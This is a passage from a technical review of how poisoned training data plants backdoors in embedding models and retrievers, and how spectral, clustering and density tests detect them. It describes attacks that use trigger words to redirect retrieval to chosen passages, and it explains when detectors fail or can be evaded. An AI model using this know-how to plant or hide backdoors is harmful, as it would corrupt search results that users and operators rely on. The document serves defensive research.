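The evidence on word frequency is less direct. According to the summary in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that the strongest directions shared by word vectors encode how common a word is. Those vectors represent single words, and pooling and contrastive training may weaken the effect in embeddings of whole texts.

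### Anisotropy and the spectrum

Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found it in almost every layer of the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. *IsoScore* (2021) adds that a highly anisotropic space need not form a cone, because embeddings can also vary unevenly around a mean of zero. This distinction matters for the spectral test because centring removes a large mean vector shared by all texts but leaves uneven variance around that mean.

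In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the unit-length embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The mean vector had a length of 0.83 in E5-base-v2, 0.59 in BGE-base and 0.19 in MiniLM. They examined five encoders more closely. Without centring, the top direction was almost exactly the direction of the mean in four of them. After centring, it was nearly perpendicular to the mean in three. A defender who skipped centring would therefore mostly measure how typical a text is.

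Contrastive training reduces anisotropy. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for this, using a matrix $W$ whose rows are unit-length embeddings.

1. With many negatives, the part of the loss that pushes texts apart is at least as large as the average cosine similarity divided by the temperature. Lowering this part therefore lowers an upper limit on the average similarity.
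2. The entries of $WW^\top$ are the cosine similarities between all the texts. If they are all positive, their sum is an upper limit on the matrix's largest eigenvalue.
3. The eigenvalues add up to the number of texts, which is fixed. If the largest one falls, the others must rise, so the spectrum becomes flatter.

The limit in step 2 is very loose. For 1,000 texts with an average similarity of 0.1, it allows a largest eigenvalue of about 101,000, although the eigenvalues add up to only 1,000. The matrix is also uncentred, so its largest eigenvalue may fall simply because the shared mean shrinks, which does not affect a test that subtracts the mean.

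The measurements are more persuasive. Gao and colleagues report that their training flattened the singular values of BERT's embeddings. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that SimCSE and E5-large use more dimensions than the original BERT-large, and use them more evenly. But some unevenness remains. In *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022), two BERT-based retrievers ranked passages better after a correction made their representations more isotropic.

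Liu and Shu compared mpnet and BGE with DeBERTa, a BERT-family model that had no contrastive training. The top direction held 32% of the variance in DeBERTa and 3–4% in the other two. To use such shares in the variance condition, they must be converted into absolute variances. If every embedding has length 1 and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is their mean, the total variance is

$$1-\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2$$

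and $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2$ is almost equal to the average cosine similarity of two random texts. The last column below is the total variance multiplied by the top direction's share. The MiniLM row follows from figures that Ren and colleagues give for Wikipedia sentences, and the others from Liu and Shu's figures for Reddit comments.

| Encoder | Average cosine | Total variance | Share in top direction | Variance in top direction |
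|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.076 | 32% | 0.024 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.889 | 3–4% | 0.027–0.036 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.480 | 3–4% | 0.014–0.019 |
| MiniLM | 0.036 | 0.964 | 2.5% | 0.024 |

The contrastively trained encoders have much flatter spectra than DeBERTa, but the variance along their top direction is not consistently lower. Their embeddings are more spread out, so the top direction holds a smaller share of a larger total variance, which comes to about the same amount. The greater spread leaves more room for a wide gap between clean and triggered queries, so contrastive training could help the spectral test in this way.

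### The variance condition for unit-length embeddings

The previous section showed that if the variance the poison adds, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², exceeds the largest clean variance, the top direction must point at least partly along Δ, the gap between the clean and poisoned means. In an image classifier, this gap has no fixed limit. But unit-length embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and ‖Δ‖² cannot exceed 4.

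Suppose that the largest clean variance is 0.05 and ‖Δ‖² is 1. ‖Δ‖² is approximately the sum of the two average cosines within groups minus twice the average between groups, so it would be about 1 if the average cosine were 0.9 between triggered queries, 0.1 between clean queries and 0 between a triggered and a clean query. The first three shares below are those in Xu and colleagues' training data and two question sets, and the last is the share of planted passages in Long and colleagues' collection. The variances and gaps are not measurements from either study.

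| Poisoned share | Added variance if ‖Δ‖² = 1 | Exceeds 0.05? | ‖Δ‖² needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0.083 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 3.0% | 0.029 | No | 1.72 |
| 0.8% | 0.008 | No | 6.30 |
| 0.048% | 0.0005 | No | 104 |

A wider gap would be enough at a 3% share, but no gap would be enough at 0.8%, because the required ‖Δ‖² is above the maximum of 4. With a clean variance of 0.05, no gap can meet the condition if the share is below about 1.3%. For planted passages at Long and colleagues' rate, the largest possible gap would add less than 0.002 to the variance, far below the top variance of every encoder in the earlier table. Tran and colleagues' stricter guarantee would require a share of at least 7.5%.

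The result at 3% depends on the assumed clean variance. All four encoders in the earlier table had a top variance below 0.05. An added variance of 0.029 would be enough with MiniLM's value of 0.024, but might not be with mpnet's range of 0.027–0.036. These values come from Reddit comments and Wikipedia sentences, and a set of questions could vary more or less.

The gap may also be much smaller than the sphere allows. According to Hugging Face's *e5 large* model card, cosine similarities in E5 fall mostly between 0.7 and 1.0 because the model was trained with a low temperature of 0.01. If triggered queries also stayed within that range, ‖Δ‖² could not exceed 0.6, and even a 9.1% share would add just under 0.05 to the variance. The test could still work for E5, because the narrow range also reduces the clean variance and a backdoor might push triggered queries outside it.

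The condition covers the worst case, so detection may still work when it isn't met. Xu and colleagues measured strong separation at both 0.8% and 3.0%. Using several singular vectors also relaxes the requirement. With ten, at least one will point partly along the gap if the added variance exceeds the tenth-largest clean variance.

### Why k-means tends to split pooled queries by topic

K-means looks for the two clusters that leave the least variance within them. If the smaller cluster holds a fraction $p$ of the queries, and the cluster means differ by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the split reduces the variance by

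$$p(1-p)\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2$$

This is the same formula as for the variance that poison adds, so a split that separates the triggered queries competes with every other way of dividing the pool. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split but 0.029 when one cluster holds 3% of the queries. In the illustrative example, the mean of the triggered 3% is at a distance of 1 from the mean of the rest, so separating them would reduce the variance by 0.029. An even split between two broad topics would reduce it by more if their means were only 0.35 apart.

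Even if the queries don't form distinct topics, splitting them can reduce the variance more than separating the triggered 3% does. If they follow a bell curve along a direction with a variance of 0.05, cutting them in half at the middle reduces the variance by 2/π times 0.05, or 0.032. At 9.1%, separating the poison would reduce the variance by 0.083, which could be the larger reduction unless an even topical split had means more than 0.58 apart.

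K-means can settle on different splits depending on its starting centres. Xu and colleagues ran it from 20 sets of starting centres, which normally means keeping the split with the least variance within clusters. This makes the result more stable but also makes k-means less likely to isolate a small triggered group by luck.

When the split follows topic, the test flags the less common topic. If 30% of the queries are about sport and k-means separates them, the smaller cluster consists of sport queries, almost all of them clean. Tamang's 35% limit would not prevent this false alarm, because 30% is below it. If the split were 45 to 55, the limit would prevent a false alarm, but the test would also miss any triggered queries.

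### Topic clusters

Testing each topic separately could remove much of the clean variance. If it lowered the largest variance in the illustrative example from 0.05 to 0.025, a 3% share in each topic would pass. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) offers some support for this approach. It found that the dominant directions in language models' embeddings differ between clusters, so a single direction computed for the whole pool can miss much of the variation within a cluster.

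The approach assumes that triggered queries remain spread across the topics. If the backdoor works by giving them similar embeddings, clustering the backdoored encoder's embeddings may put them all in one cluster. That cluster would contain few clean queries for comparison, and the other clusters would contain no triggered ones. Clustering with a trusted encoder would avoid this problem, as long as the trigger is not tied to a topic.

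Small clusters are another difficulty. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, sorted 100,000 documents into 500 topics and assigned 10,200 queries to them, but only 328 topics received any queries. Those topics averaged 31 queries each, so if 3% of the queries in an average topic were triggered, that would be about one query.

Pathak and Sharma used these topics to look for hubs, which are texts among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries, but ran neither of the two tests. Across five encoders, a separate score for each topic caught no more of the effective hubs than one score for the whole collection. They attribute this to anisotropy. The average query in a topic points partly in the same direction as the average of all queries, so a document that ranks highly throughout one topic also tends to rank highly in others.

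This explanation may not carry over to the spectral test, because hub scores use the original similarities, which include the shared mean, while the spectral test subtracts the mean before finding a direction. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either test within topic clusters of a retriever's texts.

### Query–passage pairs

A query and its matching passage are usually about the same topic, so subtracting one text's vector from the other's cancels much of what they share. For unit-length vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared length of the difference is 0.4. If all clean pairs were that similar, the total variance of their differences would be at most 0.4, compared with 0.889 for single texts in mpnet.

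Unfortunately, subtraction can also cancel the trigger. In the simplified picture of a backdoor given earlier, the trigger adds $a\mathbf{t}$ to the query vector and $b\mathbf{t}$ to the passage vector. The difference is

$$(\mathbf{q}+a\mathbf{t})-(\mathbf{p}+b\mathbf{t})=(\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{p})+(a-b)\mathbf{t}$$

If the trigger shifts both vectors equally, it cancels out of their difference. This could happen in an attack like Long and colleagues', where the query and the passage both contain grammar mistakes. Adding the vectors would keep the trigger, with a coefficient of $a+b$, but would also keep the topic.

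Subtraction looks more promising when the attacker pairs triggered queries with irrelevant passages, as Xu and colleagues did in one of their attacks. A trusted encoder should place such a query far from its passage. The backdoored encoder is less useful because its training has pulled the two together. But a trusted encoder may not have learned the trigger, so the differences may not share the single direction that the spectral test needs. In that case, the length of each difference would be a better warning sign than its projection on the top direction. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either test on pairs from a retriever's training data.

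## Does contrastive training hide poisoned examples among clean ones?

In classifiers, class labels help separate poisoned representations from clean ones. Contrastive training has no labels, so poisoned and clean representations could stay mixed even when the backdoor works. The main direct comparison of the two kinds of training uses images. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that poisoned images separated from clean ones after supervised training but mixed with them after contrastive training.

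### Supervised and contrastive backdoors in image models

Contrastive training can work without captions by making two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and treating the copies as a matching pair. Li and colleagues used three such methods. SimCLR applies the InfoNCE loss with other images in the batch as negatives. MoCo does the same with a long list of negatives from earlier batches. BYOL uses no negatives and trains one network to predict another's output for the other copy. They trained a small encoder, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images similar to CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and ImageNet100 (photos in 100 classes).

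The attacker poisoned 1% of the training images. There were no labels to change, so the attacker added the trigger only to images already in the target class. The main trigger, which is hard to see, strengthened certain frequencies across the whole image. The alternative was a 5-by-5-pixel patch. In the supervised versions of both attacks, the poisoned images also came from the target class and kept their correct labels, so the training method was the main difference.

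Li and colleagues measured the attack's success by training a classifier on the contrastive encoder's output. On CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned 98.3% of images with the frequency trigger to the target class when the encoder was trained with SimCLR, 89.1% with MoCo and 61.5% with BYOL.

### The entanglement ratio

Entanglement is the mixing of poisoned and clean examples in the same neighbourhoods of representation space. To measure it, Li and colleagues sampled 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they counted as an extra class. They then took 1,000 other clean images from the target class and found each one's $k$ nearest neighbours in the sample. The entanglement ratio of class $c$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to $c$:

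$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\frac{n_c(x)}{k}$$

Here $T$ is the set of clean target-class images, and $n_c(x)$ is the number of $x$'s neighbours that belong to $c$. If $k$ is 10 and two clean images have 3 and 5 poisoned neighbours, the ratio for the poisoned class is 40%.

After supervised training, the ratio for poisoned images was about the same as for an unrelated class. After contrastive training it was much higher. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was around 31%, level with the target class itself. If neighbours came at random from the 101 groups, each group would supply about 1%. (The paper gives the same sample sizes for every dataset, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the sampling there must have differed.)

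The pattern was similar with three other network designs and at several encoder depths. Examining a different layer can help with classifiers, but these results suggest it may not help here.

The ratio measures only the neighbours of clean images, not those of poisoned ones. If poisoned images form a tight clump inside a looser cloud of clean images, many clean images could have poisoned neighbours even though the nearest neighbours of each poisoned image are all poisoned. A high ratio is therefore compatible with a poisoned group that some other test could find.

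Mixing can also mean that no backdoor has formed. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports that after self-supervised training, which uses no labels, poisoned images lay close to clean images of their true class. The paper presents this as a way to prevent backdoors. Li and colleagues' attacks are more worrying because the backdoors worked even though the poisoned and clean images mixed.

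### How detectors performed

Li and colleagues tested two detectors and reported their recall for both kinds of training. SCAn uses a clean sample to learn how much images normally vary within a class, then checks whether two groups describe a class better than one. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the images whose training loss falls fastest, because classifiers tend to learn a trigger sooner than the content of an image.

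| Detector | Trigger | Setting | Recall, supervised | Recall, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | Frequency | 0.5% false positives | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn | Frequency | 2% false positives | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn | Patch | 0.5% false positives | 51.5% | 28.4% |
| SCAn | Patch | 2% false positives | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Frequency | 1% of images flagged | 92.8% | 2.4% |
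| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Frequency | 20% of images flagged | 99.8% | 63.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Patch | 1% of images flagged | 93.6% | 0.8% |

How much contrastive training reduces SCAn's detection rate depends on the trigger. At a 2% false-positive rate, the drop was 40 percentage points with the frequency trigger but only 9 with the patch. The patch also made a weaker backdoor, which succeeded on 33.2% of images in one SimCLR experiment and 57.0% in another. The frequency trigger was thus both more successful and harder to detect, whereas in Tran and colleagues' classifiers the most successful backdoors were the easiest to detect. Half of the 10,000 images SCAn inspected were poisoned, which is an unusually large share.

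Loss-based filtering lost nearly all its value at the strictest setting, where it flagged 1% of images. It caught 2.4% of the poison, compared with the 1% that random flagging would catch. The loss still carried some information, since flagging 5% of images caught 39.6% of the poison with the frequency trigger.

Activation clustering also failed, although Li and colleagues gave it the class labels that contrastive training lacks. They computed each class's silhouette score, which should be highest for the class that contains poison. With SimCLR and the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the target class scored lower than some clean classes, so the test would have flagged a clean class instead. Li and colleagues did not report how many poisoned images were in the target class's smaller cluster, so k-means may still have separated some of the poison, even though the silhouette score failed to identify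 the class.

Contrastive training may not be the only reason for this failure. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), activation clustering did similarly poorly against a different frequency trigger in an ordinary classifier, flagging every clean image in the target class and missing 56.64% of the poisoned ones. Li and colleagues did not test spectral signatures.

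### Why the trigger mixes with the content

In supervised training, the label alone can connect the trigger to the target class, and the network can ignore everything else in a poisoned image. Li and colleagues argue that a contrastive encoder has to learn both the trigger, which links the poisoned images to one another, and the content, which links them to clean images of the target class.

A short derivation supports this argument. It comes from Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced the frequency attack. Suppose a poisoned image's representation is a mixture of its content $\mathbf{x}$ and the trigger $\mathbf{r}$, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. If a prime marks the image's other copy, the similarity of the two copies is

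$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{x}'+\alpha^2\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{r}'+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{r}'+\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}'\right)$$

Training increases this sum, which it can do by making the contents more alike, the triggers more alike, or the trigger and the content more like each other. Every poisoned image shows the target class, so the last option moves the trigger's representation towards that class. The weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the trigger and the content contribute equally, and falls to 0.09 when the trigger makes up 90% of the mixture.

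A trigger that is too strong should therefore weaken a contrastive attack, and Li and colleagues found that it did. As they strengthened the frequency trigger, the supervised attack's success rose to about 100% and stayed there, while the contrastive attacks' success rose and then fell. The entanglement ratio followed a similar course. Patch triggers showed the same pattern as they grew. With SimCLR, a patch 1 pixel wide succeeded on 9.8% of images, one 5 pixels wide on 57.0%, and one 10 pixels wide on 0.1%.

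### Does the explanation apply to text pairs?

In these image attacks, both halves of a matching pair come from the same picture, so the attacker has to use the picture's content to reach the target class. An attacker who poisons query–passage pairs can choose the matching passage. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares such control over text to changing labels in supervised learning. Whether triggered queries mix with clean ones should then depend on which passages the attacker chooses.

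Long and colleagues kept each poisoned query paired with its correct answer. The encoder still has to distinguish that answer from wrong passages, so the query's vector must still encode its topic. This is the closest case to the image attacks, but the poisoned pairs cover many topics, so training doesn't pull triggered queries towards any single one. Triggered queries would probably stay near clean queries on the same subjects, but the trigger would shift them all in a similar direction, by an amount that may be large or small.

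If the attacker pairs every triggered query with the same passage, encoding a query's topic increases the loss, because it moves the query's vector closer to wrong passages on that topic. The loss is lowest when all triggered queries have nearly the same vector, close to that of the chosen passage.

This should make poisoned examples easier to detect with the spectral test. If the chosen passage is a typical text, its expected squared distance from the clean mean equals the encoder's total variance, which is 0.964 for MiniLM. That is close to the gap of 1 assumed in the earlier example, so a 9.1% poisoned share would meet the variance condition, but a 0.8% share would not.

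Some attacks on text work this way. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the matching passages and directed many triggered questions to one answer, so that all triggered "who" questions, for example, could lead to "Jordan". They planted several such backdoors at once, each with its own trigger, and trained them to interfere with one another as little as possible. This could produce several tight groups in different directions, each with a smaller share of the queries. A test that uses several singular vectors, like the one Le and colleagues used for code, would suit this attack better than one that uses only the first.

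Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, attacked a BERT sentence encoder during contrastive training. In one version, they trained triggered sentences to match the embedding of a chosen sentence, with a success rate of up to 97.70%. In another, they trained each triggered sentence towards the exact opposite of its own clean embedding. The gap is then easy to calculate. If clean embeddings have mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, their opposites have mean $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and the same spread, so

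$$\|\Delta\|^2=4\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2$$

With the mean lengths that Ren and colleagues measured, this value is 1.39 for BGE-base but 0.14 for MiniLM. The same attack could be easy to detect with the spectral test in one encoder and hard to detect in another.

Xu and colleagues measured strong separation with both tests, whether the attacker tied triggered queries to one document or to many. Li and colleagues' explanation therefore doesn't apply to every attack on text.

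### Finding poison by its density

Even in image models, poisoned examples could still be detected when they mixed with clean ones. Li and colleagues found that images with the trigger lay much closer together than clean images of any one class. They used this to build a filter with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with at least a minimum number of neighbours within a fixed distance into clusters. The filter removes the densest clusters and needs no class labels. The table shows its results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

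| Poisoned share | Minimum neighbours | Recall | False-positive rate | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

With 1% of the images poisoned, the looser setting removed about 5,000 clean images along with 483 of the 500 poisoned ones. The stricter setting removed only about 200 clean images but left 100 poisoned ones, which were enough to keep the backdoor working on 43.8% of images. OPTICS, a related algorithm that depends less on its settings, reached 99.6% recall with no false positives at the same poisoning rate, but it took 1.5 hours, compared with about 10 seconds for DBSCAN.

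A density filter can find a tight group of poisoned images that tests based on means miss, because it depends on the images' distances from one another. If the group lies near the centre of the clean images, the gap between the two means is small and adds little variance. The poisoned images would even get low spectral signature scores, because they project close to the mean.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, developed this idea into a defence that works during training.

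1. After each pass through the data, find the distance from each image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and select the images with the shortest distances as candidates.
2. Measure how far each candidate is from ten known clean images of every class, and keep the candidates that are far from all classes.
3. Repeat this after later passes, keeping only the candidates selected each time, until the set stops changing.
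4. Add other images that lie close to the remaining candidates.
5. Fine-tune the encoder to push the suspected images apart, then continue training without them.

Zhu and colleagues tested the frequency attack with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL on the same three datasets, again with 1% poisoning. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 49.1–99.0% of images. Li and colleagues' DBSCAN filter, followed by retraining, reduced the success rate to 37.1–74.7%. Also removing suspicious parts of the network reduced it to 13.1–35.3%. DIFT reduced it to 0–5.3% and lowered accuracy by 0.1–4.4 percentage points.

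These figures describe the whole defence, not only the detector. Without the fine-tuning in step 5, the attack still succeeded on 86.4% of images with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The main paper shows precision and recall only in charts, where recall is low before step 4 and high after it. Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with other density filters but not with spectral signatures or activation clustering.

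Step 2 seems to conflict with the entanglement result. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, poisoned candidates were clearly farther from the known clean images than clean candidates were. If poisoned images mix with the target class, they should be close to that class's examples. The two results compare poisoned images with different clean images, which may explain part of the conflict. The clean candidates are in unusually dense areas, probably near the middle of a class, while Li and colleagues sampled clean images at random. Step 2 also needs clean examples of every class, so a retriever's operator would have to replace the classes with something else, such as topics.

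Zhu and colleagues also explain the clustering with a theorem that puts an upper limit on the distance between representations. The full formula for this limit grows with the number of training steps and contains a term that strong poisoning does not reduce, so the measured distances are better evidence that poisoned images cluster.

### When poisoned images look isolated

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found the opposite sign of poison. They studied CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images. In most of their attacks, the attacker added a trigger to an image and replaced its caption with one that mentioned a banana. This caption has the same role as the attacker's chosen passage in a poisoned text pair.

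Their simplest score is $d_k(q)$, the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A long distance is suspicious here. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours. If $k$ is 2, $d_k(q)$ is 0.6, and the neighbours' own distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is the average of 2 and 3, or 2.5. A score well above 1 means that the image is in a sparser area than its neighbours. Huang and colleagues compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 images and their captions, using $k=16$.

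One study trained CLIP on 2.3 million image–caption pairs and poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of them. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SLOF detected the poisoned pairs with an AUROC between 97.10 and 99.96 across ten attacks. With a vision transformer, the range was 71.48 to 98.51.

The lowest score with each encoder came from the attack that kept the original captions and added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. With ResNet-50, SLOF had an 11.23% false-positive rate when catching 95% of these poisoned images, compared with 0.25% for the same patch with replaced captions. This fits the idea that poison is easier to find when the attacker chooses which caption goes with each image, although the two attacks also had different poisoning rates.

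Huang and colleagues cite spectral signatures and activation clustering but tested neither, because they compared only methods that apply to CLIP. Their statement that existing backdoor detectors fail is therefore based on tests of other methods. One of these was Anti-Backdoor Learning, whose AUROC never exceeded 65.43 in their main experiments, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' result for loss-based filtering.

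### Dense or sparse?

Li, Zhu and their colleagues treat short distances to neighbours as suspicious, while Huang and colleagues treat long ones as suspicious. Much of the difference comes from the number of poisoned examples in the comparison set. Li and colleagues clustered the whole training set, which contained at least 500 poisoned images, so each poisoned image could have many poisoned neighbours. At a 0.01% poisoning rate, a batch of 2,048 usually contains no other poisoned image, so the nearest neighbours are clean images, which are farther away.

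Huang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for the patch attack. The last column gives results for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

| Poisoned share | Expected poisoned images per batch | AUROC, distance to $k$-th neighbour | AUROC, SLOF | AUROC, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.29 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 69.82 |
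| 1% | 20 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00 | 99.87 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39 | 63.00 | 1.18 |
| 10%, with $k=256$ | 205 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 0.00 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, poisoned images nearly always had higher LID scores than clean ones, but at 1% they nearly always had lower scores. SLOF weakened only at 10%, and raising $k$ to 256, more than the expected number of poisoned images in the batch, restored its performance. The number of poisoned neighbours can't be the whole explanation. At 5%, a batch contains about 102 poisoned images, far more than the 16 neighbours the score considers, yet the distance score still ranked essentially every poisoned image above every clean one. Unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, poisoned images in this model were apparently farther from one another than clean images were from their neighbours.

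Neighbour distances have an advantage over the spectral test when poison is very rare, because they don't depend on the poisoned examples affecting the variance of the whole set. But a distance score also flags other unusual examples. Huang and colleagues' top-ranked images included notices that a picture was no longer available, and near-identical birthday cakes that appeared 798 times with the same caption. The cakes acted as an accidental backdoor, and a trigger pattern reconstructed from them worked on 92.38% of test images. A text collection could contain similar but possibly harmless material, such as error pages and repeated boilerplate.

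The size of the comparison set would matter in the same way for planted passages. A random sample of 2,048 passages from Long and colleagues' collection would contain about one planted passage, while the full collection contains 10,000 of them. If the trigger moved these passages away from ordinary text and towards one another, a planted passage would look isolated in the sample but have many close neighbours in the full collection.

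*BackdoorIDS* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing an image only with masked versions of itself. It hides more and more of the image, embeds each version and clusters the embeddings with DBSCAN. A clean image's embeddings tend to form one cluster. With a backdoored image, the trigger keeps the embeddings close together until the mask disrupts it, and then they jump, which splits them into more than one cluster. A similar test for text could remove a query's words step by step, which would let a search service check each query as it arrives.

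## Do triggered queries stand apart in backdoored text retrievers?

Triggered questions stood apart from most clean ones in the one published evaluation that appears to have run both tests on backdoored text retrievers. Xu and colleagues compared seven detectors, and spectral signatures separated the two groups best. But they report results as a distance from chance, which does not show how many triggered questions a defender would catch. Some of the separation also appeared when the test was fitted to clean questions alone, so the source of the separation is uncertain.

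### The backdoored retrievers

Xu and colleagues attacked agentic search, in which a language model searches repeatedly and writes each new query based on what it has already read. The retriever receives the user's original question joined to the model's latest query, so a trigger in the question is present in every search.

They planted backdoors in two contrastively trained encoders, E5 and Contriever. Each training set contained 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total). For the untargeted backdoor, they paired each triggered query with a passage that the original retriever ranked among the least relevant, so that useful evidence would drop out of the results. For the targeted backdoor, they paired every triggered query with the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral.

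Both backdoors worked. The table shows answer quality for E5 with the trigger word "author". F1 here measures word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one.

| Backdoor | Questions | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | HotpotQA | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| Untargeted | TriviaQA | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| Targeted | HotpotQA | 57.04 | 28.07 |
| Targeted | TriviaQA | 71.15 | 48.67 |

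Without the trigger, these scores were at most 2.4 points below the original retriever's, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the backdoor. With the trigger, the targeted retriever returned the Pavia article in every search.

Xu and colleagues trained untargeted backdoors with three triggers, "author", "how" and "##", but tested detection only with "author". They do not name the retriever they used in the detection tests, but the F1 scores beside the untargeted backdoor results are E5's, so the findings probably do not cover Contriever.

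The detection sets consisted of unmodified questions, some of which happened to contain "author". This makes the test realistic if such questions activate the backdoor as inserted triggers do, which they did for the untargeted backdoor. On questions that already contained the word, F1 fell from 56.43 with the original E5 to 21.71 with the backdoored one on HotpotQA, and from 82.54 to 66.74 on TriviaQA. Xu and colleagues give no comparable figures for the targeted backdoor.

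### How well the tests separated triggered questions

The detection sets contained 8 triggered questions for TriviaQA and 30 for MuSiQue. Xu and colleagues ran both tests 200 times on each set, with a new random sample of 128 unlabelled questions for fitting each time. They summarise the runs by the average distance of the AUROC from 50:

$$D=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\left|\mathrm{AUROC}_i-50\right|$$

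A score of 50, the maximum, means that every run separated the groups perfectly. On TriviaQA, with the untargeted backdoor, spectral signatures scored 44.29 and activation clustering scored 32.46. The MuSiQue results cover both backdoors and all seven detectors. The five detectors besides spectral signatures and activation clustering are simple baselines or adaptations of methods designed for other models.

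| Detector | What it measures | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Distance from the mean along the top direction | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| TopK instability | Change in the top three results when a word is added | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| Activation clustering | Closeness to the smaller cluster | 41.22 | 35.29 |
| PICCOLO | Similarity to a reconstructed trigger | 39.99 | 26.72 |
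| Neural Cleanse | Similarity to a reconstructed trigger | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| STRIP | Variety of results when questions are spliced together | 20.59 | 22.31 |
| RAP | Movement of the embedding when a word is added | 11.35 | 6.33 |

The spectral test did better than PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse, even though it needs only the embeddings and they need a clean retriever for comparison. Xu and colleagues also show that an attacker can reduce the separation of triggered queries by processing the retriever further after planting the backdoor.

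Random scores would not give a distance of zero, because an AUROC based on few triggered questions varies a lot by chance. With $m$ triggered and $n$ clean questions, the standard deviation of the AUROC under random scoring, as a fraction of 1, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

A typical MuSiQue run scores about 26 triggered and 846 clean questions, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. The average distance from 50 would be about 0.8 times that, or 4.6. On TriviaQA, with about 7 triggered questions per run, the average distance would be 8.7. RAP's 6.33 is therefore barely better than chance, but the results for spectral signatures and activation clustering are far above chance.

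The targeted backdoor was harder to detect than the untargeted one, although pairing every triggered query with one passage should produce a tight group that the spectral test can find. This may be because the untargeted attack also pulls triggered queries in a common direction. Query embeddings share a large mean vector, and a passage that points away from that mean scores low for almost every question. The least relevant passages for different questions may therefore lie close together, farther from ordinary questions than an article about a cathedral does. The word "author" may also activate the targeted backdoor less reliably when it occurs naturally.

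The difference may also be due to chance. The 200 runs vary only in which questions the test was fitted to. They all use the same triggered questions and one trained retriever per backdoor, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the retrievers were trained again.

### The measure ignores direction

Suppose a test has an AUROC of 90 in one run and 10 in the next. Its average distance from 50 is 40, which looks strong, but its average AUROC is 50. In the second run, clean questions nearly always scored higher than triggered ones, so a defender who flagged the highest scores would have flagged almost only clean questions.

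Xu and colleagues chose this measure so that runs in opposite directions would not cancel out. This suits their purpose, because an attacker hiding a backdoor must remove separation in either direction. A defender must choose which end of the scale to flag, so the average AUROC is more informative for defense. Where both figures are available, they can be used to estimate how often the test pointed the wrong way.

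Let $M$ be the average AUROC. The runs above 50 and the runs below it contribute $P$ and $N$ to the average distance, so $P+N=D$ and $P-N=M-50$. Subtracting gives

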